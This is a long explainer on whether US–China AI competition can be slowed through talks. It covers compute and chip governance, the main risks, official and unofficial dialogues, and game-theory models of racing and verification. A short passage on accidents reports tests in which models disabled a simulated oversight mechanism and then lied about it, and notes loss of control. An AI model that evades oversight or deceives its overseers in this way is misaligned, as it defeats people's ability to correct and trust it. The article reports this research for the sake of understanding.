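# Can the US–China AI race be restrained by negotiation?

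## What is the US–China AI race, and what would slowing it mean?

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to be first to benefit from it economically and militarily. Companies develop most of the technology, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leading in the United States. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Both governments regard AI as a source of national power, and both countries' armed forces want it for weapons, planning and intelligence.

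American officials often describe AI as a race. In clips that open the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States is first and China second, and that he wants to keep it that way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum describes an "AI arms race" that the country must not lose. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

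It is less clear that both countries are racing toward the same goal. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, American firms are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and by early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. Chinese firms mostly compete on getting more out of fewer chips, spreading their models around the world by giving them away, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Beijing supports this with its "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, education, health care and research. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who does talk about AGI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing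 power and AGI. A deal that slowed only the training of ever stronger models would therefore affect the contest that American firms care about most, but would not limit the use of AI in robots and factories.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, analyze data and do many other tasks. A frontier model becomes ordinary within about a year, as more capable models are released.

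*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how developers make these models. The survey drew on more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries and organizations, including China. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. Each time the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers reward the model for good answers and penalize bad ones until it behaves roughly as they want. Then they connect it to tools such as a web browser and release it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs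 hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI development depends on data, skilled people, research ideas and compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Compute can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, a figure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards* takes from Bengio's survey. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

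Proposals to restrain AI usually start with chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why. Outsiders can detect a large training cluster because it fills a data center and draws a conspicuous amount of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to ship them. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has can estimate what it is able to train. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. None of this is true of algorithms, which can be sent by email, or of researchers' knowledge. The United States already takes advantage of this difference through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad.

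Tracking AI chips appeals to diplomats because it could replace trust between governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can locate nearly all AI chips and confirm that their use is harmless, they can be confident that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret.

Even so, restricting chips would only partly restrain AI progress. Bengio and colleagues cite projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year, so a fixed cap on compute would still allow a better model every year. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because the stronger model must already exist, but it helps others catch up cheaply. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek,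 of distilling its models on a large scale.

Publishing a model spreads the technology even further. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can run or alter it and no one can recall it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the top American ones are not. The two governments would have to reach any agreement about a model before its weights go online.

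### The dangers that talks might address

People who want the two governments to talk have quite different fears in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Misuse is the easiest risk to discuss, because neither government would gain if criminals or terrorists used a capable model to break into computer systems or to help make a biological or chemical weapon. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said new talks were meant to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons at the top of its suggested agenda.

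They also warn of accidents. A model that invents facts or writes defective code can do great harm if it helps to run a power grid. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This can happen without malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted its training. In other laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

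Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade; other analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about the odds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists loss of control among "catastrophic and existential risks" and calls for dangerous models to be tested before release. But it ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing today, and says the conditions that could set off a catastrophe are poorly understood. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the mostly Chinese group that produced the paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

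Military escalation is a separate worry, which the World Internet Conference group expressly leaves out. AI in weapons or command systems could turn a misreading into a war, or speed up a crisis until no human has time to stop it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general quoted by CNAS (2024), said he spends his retirement meeting with Chinese counterparts because of autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command.

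Finally, there is lasting dominance, in which one side gets so far ahead in AI that the other can never recover. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, suggests that a country even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Amodei also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent, and he proposes that a coalition of democracies deny advanced chips to its adversaries. He has a commercial stake in this policy, since it would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. By contrast, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as serving the same aim of containing China and preserving American supremacy.

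The fear that the other country will become dominant does more than the other fears to keep the race going. A terrorist attack or a runaway AI system would hurt both countries, so both have a reason to cooperate on preventing them. Dominance would hurt only the loser, and each government guards against it by moving faster, which the other finds threatening. Moving faster also makes the shared dangers worse. Bengio and colleagues call it a "race to the bottom" when competition leads rivals to cut safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

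### Degrees of restraint

"Slowing the race" can mean almost anything from a seminar to a shutdown. The table runs from the weakest measure to the strongest.

| Measure | What each side would do | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Share research, risk assessments and test methods | Very little |
| Warning of incidents | Alert the other government to a serious AI accident or attack | Whether a warning came, which may emerge only later |
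| Common testing | Test models for the same dangers by comparable methods | The results, and that the tested model is the one in use |
| Banning particular uses | Keep AI out of certain decisions, such as a nuclear launch | How software works inside secret military systems |
| Limiting the pace or scale of training | Cap the compute in a training run, or the rate at which it grows | Where the chips are and what they are computing |
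| Halting | Stop training more capable models | The same, and that no hidden data center exists |

The first four measures are limited agreements that manage particular risks without slowing development. Only the last two are a mutual slowdown, a commitment by both countries to develop more capable AI more slowly than they could. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI said they would in September 2026, does not create a mutual slowdown.

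The measures in the right-hand column do not get steadily harder from top to bottom. A ban on a military use requires each side to give up little, but it is close to impossible to check from outside. A cap on training requires giving up a great deal, but it is easier to check because it concerns large buildings full of countable objects. This may be part of why bans on uses have so far taken the form of statements. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made this conditional on the other doing the same; each thought it sensible anyway and said so at the same meeting.

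They would keep the official talks near the top of the table for now, as a regular exchange between technical experts in which nobody trades concessions. Others they discuss want more. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and biosecurity. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would accept modest constraints on American capabilities in return for constraints on China's. Qiao and colleagues want countries to report incidents jointly, make their safety tests comparable, and verify each other's safety commitments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, openly rejected a moratorium in September 2026, saying it would hand China the competitive edge.

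A numerical cap also requires agreement on how to decide which models it covers. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by what it can do and set no threshold for training compute, whereas Amodei's proposal for American law starts from one. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but an inspector could apply a compute threshold before training ends.

### Official and unofficial talks

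Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. As usually defined, Track 1 is formal diplomacy between governments, Track 2 involves only unofficial participants such as scholars, former officials and company experts, and Track 1.5 includes both officials and unofficial participants (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*).

All three have dealt with AI. The first official dialogue on AI was in Geneva on May 14, 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say it went badly, partly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The governments held no more formal discussions of AI risks for two years, until a summit in May 2026 allowed them to resume. While the Geneva delegations met, American and Chinese experts with close government ties were holding a longer-running and more detailed exchange in Thailand, which DefenseScoop's *Experts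 link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) previewed. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 brought Chinese government agencies together with American participants, including the Asia Society, to discuss AI and other topics.

Although unofficial participants cannot bind anyone, they can try out ideas that an official could not safely raise and find out whether the two sides mean the same thing by the same words. Shanahan recalled that the Americans and Chinese in his group talked past each other on "lethal autonomous weapons" for some time before they noticed that their definitions differed. A dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has since worked on a glossary, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the two teams set out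 to compare their understandings of each term instead of forcing a common one. Clarifying terms is still necessary. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, but since the September 2026 summit the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and it says that China agreed to the term.

Unofficial talks have their own weaknesses. Xu and Sun complain that most participants come from foreign policy and the military, and few build AI. But adding AI developers raises the risk, examined in IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, that a frank conversation about dangerous systems could teach the other side how to make them.

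The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of official talks from that announcement. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei also warned that Chinese firms might pull ahead. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to open a channel on AI risk.

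## When can rivals stop racing without trusting each other?

Two governments can hold back together without trusting each other if each expects to do better by keeping a promise than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two ways this can happen. In the first, each side prefers joint restraint even to winning the race, so it needs only enough assurance that the other will hold back too. In the second, each side wants to cheat but expects the other to find out soon enough to make cheating a mistake. Whether either applies to AI depends mostly on how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain, and how fast.

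### The payoff tables

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice in advance. The illustrative numbers below show the payoffs for each outcome, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the 5 for racing alone the temptation (T), the 3 for mutual restraint the reward (R), the 1 for mutual racing the punishment (P), and the 0 for holding back alone the sucker's payoff (S). If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3. Trust would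 not help, because a government that was certain the other would hold back would still gain by racing.

In the stag hunt, winning alone is worth less than stopping together:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. A government might see AI this way if it thought that the winner of a race would probably lose control of what it had built. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back.

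Each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Let q be that probability. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4q ≥ q + 2, or q ≥ 2/3. A government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both stopped, while one that is 70% sure will hold back.

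One side may also prefer a race to mutual restraint. Suppose it values racing alone at 5, mutual racing at 3, mutual restraint at 2 and holding back alone at 0. Game theorists call this deadlock. That side races whatever the other does, and an agreement to stop would leave it worse off even with perfect inspections. A government might think this way if it expected to win or saw little danger in the technology. Its rival could still offer something else in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

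### Which game are they playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares what a country gains by cutting safety to go faster with what it loses. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B, but if either accelerates by cutting safety, both lose c. Two equally cautious countries each have a half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains (½ − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual caution is stable, as in the stag hunt, because neither country benefits from accelerating alone.

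For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Two governments will race if they put the shared danger at 2, but could agree not to if they put it at 3.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, does a similar calculation with the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, its probability must exceed 50% before mutual restraint becomes stable. That threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and xAI founder Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a deal with China should be possible in principle.

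Mutual restraint can be possible in principle and still be very hard to achieve. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At an 11% risk of catastrophe, the game is barely a stag hunt, and under the essay's payoffs each side must be 90% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. At a 20% risk, being 44% sure is enough. If losing is instead five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% risk rises to 71%. The essay is right that fear of the other country's victory does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the standard of proof that a treaty would have to meet.

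*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and both countries end up cutting safety work to the minimum. But the formula leaves out safety, so slowing down alone can only make a country less secure. The model may describe a government that cares only about relative power, but it is not evidence that governments must think that way.

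### Catching a cheat in time

Real governments choose again and again, which gives them a way out even of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both hold back, and that each will race forever once it catches the other racing. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

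R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If cheating goes unseen for k periods, the cheater collects T in each of them and P in every period after that. Cheating is therefore worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. At δ = 0.9, restraint holds if detection takes six periods, since 0.9⁶ = 0.53, but fails if it takes seven, since 0.9⁷ = 0.48. Keeping the agreement is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. If a period is three months, inspectors have a year and a half to detect cheating.

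The agreement can survive longer periods of hidden cheating when the rivals are more patient. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, it survives 13 periods, but with a δ of 0.8 it survives only three. The threat to race forever must also be believable, which is difficult because carrying it out would hurt the side that punishes as well.

A larger problem is that the argument assumes a cheater can still be punished later. Suppose a cheater builds superintelligence during the hidden periods and uses it to stay ahead permanently. It then collects 5 in every period, so cheating is worth 50 and restraint 30. Cheating is worth more whatever the value of δ. Deterrence then depends on discovering the cheating before a breakout (a dash past the agreed limits) succeeds, rather than within six periods. Later sections discuss how satellites, inspectors and chips might shorten the delay in discovery.

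Abraham and colleagues included this problem in a second version of their model, in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and ends the game when it does. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which can make patience worthwhile. In the earlier example, the gain from accelerating was 2.4. If the shared cost is 1 and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any round, restraint holds as long as steady development earns about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, steady development must earn 1.4 more. A deal that would hold while AGI seemed distant could therefore collapse as it came near.

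### Could a winner's lead be permanent?

A decisive first-mover advantage is a lead that would let the first country with superintelligence overpower the others before they could catch up. The pessimistic results above depend heavily on assuming this advantage, which may not exist.

Nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo that. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, choose its moves at random, or even smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. Nobody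 can safely invade North Korea, even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

If Fearon is right, a country can survive coming second, which narrows the gap between A and B and reduces the temptation to cheat. Even if cheating were discovered late, the rival could still respond. However, his argument is about conquest, and he takes no view on AI systems that act on their own. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that beliefs matter as much as facts, because a government that expects its rival to gain a disarming weapon may attack first even if no such weapon is possible.

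*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that the winner takes nearly everything, and reaches the disturbing result that the risk of a shared disaster, however terrible, gives neither country a reason to wait. Each country must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let its rival do so. If the system turns out to be uncontrollable, everyone suffers the same disaster whoever deployed it, so the disaster cancels out when a country compares the two options.

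If deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, a country in Tan's model deploys whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, however large the potential disaster. But once the disaster is counted, the break-even prize is 37.5 for a disaster that causes a loss of 100, and 262.5 for a loss of 1,000. When the prize is between 12.5 and the break-even prize, a rational country deploys at an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region," and it widens as the potential disaster grows.

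The argument is weakest at the phrase "or let its rival do so," because the disaster cancels out only if somebody deploys in either case. If neither country deployed, there would be no disaster. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will build AGI in any case, but in their model the shared harm disappears if both develop it cautiously, so a large enough danger can make mutual caution stable. Tan acknowledges this difference and says that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. So the two models do not really contradict each other. They differ on whether two countries that are already racing can each come to expect the other to stop, a question about diplomacy that neither model answers.

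Another remedy in Tan's model, largely separate from inspections, is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. In the example with a disaster of 100, a 40% share would make the two thresholds meet at 62.5 and eliminate the suicide region. Tan thinks verification alone would slow the race during development but leave it unstable at the end, when a breakout is most tempting.

Tan describes another trap for well-meaning racers. A side that believes its own safety work is better than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger the worse the disaster would be. In the same example, the threshold for deployment falls from 12.5 to zero if a side believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who all also have a business interest in being first.

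### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how dangerous an AI race becomes if it continues. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, and disaster at 0, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

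Their most surprising result concerns information. For two teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Knowing where teams stand in the race is dangerous because it lets them see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that doesn't know its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning by taking a small risk, and it bears that risk even if it would have won anyway. When two teams know that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety can decide the race, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

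This complicates treaty design, because inspections that show whether a rival is complying may also show how far along it is. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), reaches a milder conclusion, because openness can also reveal that the rivals are far apart, in which case they compete less. In its model, races are safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, except where a small lead all but guarantees victory. People who fear superintelligence have that case in mind. Neither model includes a treaty, so they show how secrecy affects a race but not how openness could help end one.

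*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, adds time to the model. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. A state that deploys the powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a shared disaster, which is always worse than losing.

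When enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, being behind makes it reckless, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A policy meant to keep a rival one step behind could therefore increase the danger. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cheating on safety, the danger is greatest when the rivals are neck and neck.

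Safer technology can also increase the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both sides always deploy the most powerful version when each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they wait or choose something weaker. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because it would tempt both sides to try. Further improvements would eventually bring the danger down again. Lower enmity is the only change that never makes matters worse in this model, and the same is true in Armstrong's.

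### Do the reasons for racing favor cooperation?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two premises of the case for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that want above all to survive. It argues from these premises that racing creates three dangers.

The first is war. If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished, or to steal the model. A country could avoid this only if its rival did not understand what was coming, did not know how close the project was, or expected to win. In the first case, there would be no reason to race. In the second, the project would have to stay secret, which is unlikely at that scale. In the third, the race would be close, which would leave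 no time for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match gradual progress, and a sudden leap gives developers the least time to learn how to control the system. The third danger is that whoever commands a machine that can defeat every foreign army can probably also overpower their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

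This is a strong reply to people who promise total victory and dismiss the risks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superpowers therefore face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that verification "could be far from perfect." That is harder to accept. Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. As printed, it gives 2 to a side that cooperates alone and 0 to a side that races alone, so cooperating is always best and there is no dilemma. The 2 and the 0 seem to have been swapped by mistake. Switching them back makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1/9 chance that the other will too.

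A threshold of 11% would make a treaty easy, but it follows from the choice of 10 and 2 as payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would be one half, and if it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which building is the safer choice. Suppose America believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If both outcomes are equally fatal, a country that puts survival first would build. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would too. Adding the danger of war would lower that figure, so if building carried a 30% chance of ruin in total, 70% confidence would be enough. The argument shows that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. But nobody has measured the probabilities that determine whether it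 is dangerous enough to make a loosely verified treaty safe.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the danger would have to be for rivals to stop racing. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each side still needs to believe that the other will pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other kept racing. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

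A mutual pause is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it will join a pause however mild the catastrophe would be, because it gives up almost nothing by being cautious. The laggard will not join until the catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. When both sides pause in this model, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, but safely. That is closer to a slow, careful race than to the ban the institute wants, and a country that expected to lose such a race might view it differently from a ban.

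More recent work puts more weight on the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on Katzke and Futerman and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the model, cooperation brings the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, and repeating the game or allowing preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would instead use the threat of sabotage to deter any bid for dominance.

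### What the models leave out

Almost all of these models have only two players, far fewer than the real race. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, but the companies have their own incentives to race, and several compete within each country. Adding competitors can by itself raise the danger. In Armstrong's model, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and enmity is at its highest, the risk of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. A treaty between the two governments removes that pressure only if each can restrain its own companies.

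Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that the American election cycle can make a decision that is bad for the country good for the party in power. In the repeated game, this means a lower δ, because a president who may be gone in two years has less reason to care about punishment in five. The other side must also consider whether the next president will keep the bargain.

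Disagreement about the risk may be the most serious omission. In the earlier case, mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one government believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 2%, the first is in a stag hunt and would stop if the other did. The second is in a prisoner's dilemma and would cheat even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Better inspections might deter the second government by catching it sooner, but they would not change its mind about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the things that could overturn their results.

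The two countries may not have the same goal. If China mainly wants to put AI to use, it would give up less than the United States by agreeing to slow the development of frontier AI. But Washington might notice this and wonder whether China's offer was meant to reduce a shared danger or to give China time to catch up.

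## Why does each government want to move fast?

People who worry about AI safety often tell the journalist Derek Thompson that the United States must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) adds that people around the industry often defend American strategy right after admitting they are not experts on China. Their argument rests on a guess about what Beijing wants. It also assumes that American companies and officials would slow down without Chinese competition, which is doubtful.

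### The American plan to win

The Trump administration published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. In a statement at the front, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025). They would speed up innovation, partly by removing regulation, and build data centers, chip factories and power supply. They would also promote American AI abroad, tighten export controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

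According to the official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, the country must have the strongest AI systems and also lead in applying them, because growth and jobs come from use. The plan also covers safety, with research on controlling models and on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), and tests of frontier models for national security risks. But the administration lists that research under the heading of accelerating innovation, and none of these measures would require anyone to slow down.

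American fear of Chinese dominance comes in two versions. In one, China wins suddenly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that Bessent expects that a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. James Fearon is similarly skeptical. But the idea has influential supporters. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended developing AGI ahead of China through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, The Decoder reported.

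In the other version, China wins gradually. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes a cycle in which Chinese companies give their models away, factories use them, and the factories produce data that nobody else has, which then improves the models. The commission calls this cycle a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage," according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Because open models also reduce the compute needed to put AI to work, the cycle depends less and less on the best chips.

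A treaty that slowed frontier training would ease the fear of sudden defeat. It would not ease the fear of gradual defeat, and might worsen it, because American firms would be slowing down in the part of the race where they lead.

### American military motives

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that China could overtake the United States in technology and so threaten America's economic and military edge. He added that the AI race could decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, reported his remarks in Chinese in *五角大楼承认中国有可能在科技竞赛中超越美国* (2026).

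The US government sees its lead in ships and missiles shrinking, which gives it an extra reason to protect its lead in AI. In its annual report on the Chinese armed forces, the Pentagon called their recent buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). A Washington defense consultancy has since found that China spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, 2026, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*).

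The military motive conflicts with a slowdown more for some weapons than for others. In February 2026 the Pentagon launched a program called Drone Dominance to field large numbers of cheap attack drones, which hardly need a frontier model. Hacking gains more from a better model, which can find more weaknesses and work with less supervision. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers affiliated with China used AI to attack 30 organizations, largely without human direction, and broke into several. Chinese state hackers have also placed themselves inside American energy, water and communications networks, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. Asked about such attacks in May 2026, Trump said that "what they do, we do too." A limit on frontier models would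 therefore hold back hacking, a weapon that both countries already use.

### A race that would go on without China

Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, and Brookings cites a projection that spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the United States invested 23 times as much in AI as China did, according to *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*.

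Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, thinks American investors are betting that a handful of model companies will capture a vast market, while Chinese money goes into factories and specialized uses (Asia Times, 2026). His remarks flatter China's strategy but describe the American bet fairly. If only a few companies can win, OpenAI has as much to fear from Google and Anthropic as from DeepSeek. A company that fell behind its American rivals would lose customers, researchers and investors regardless of what China did.

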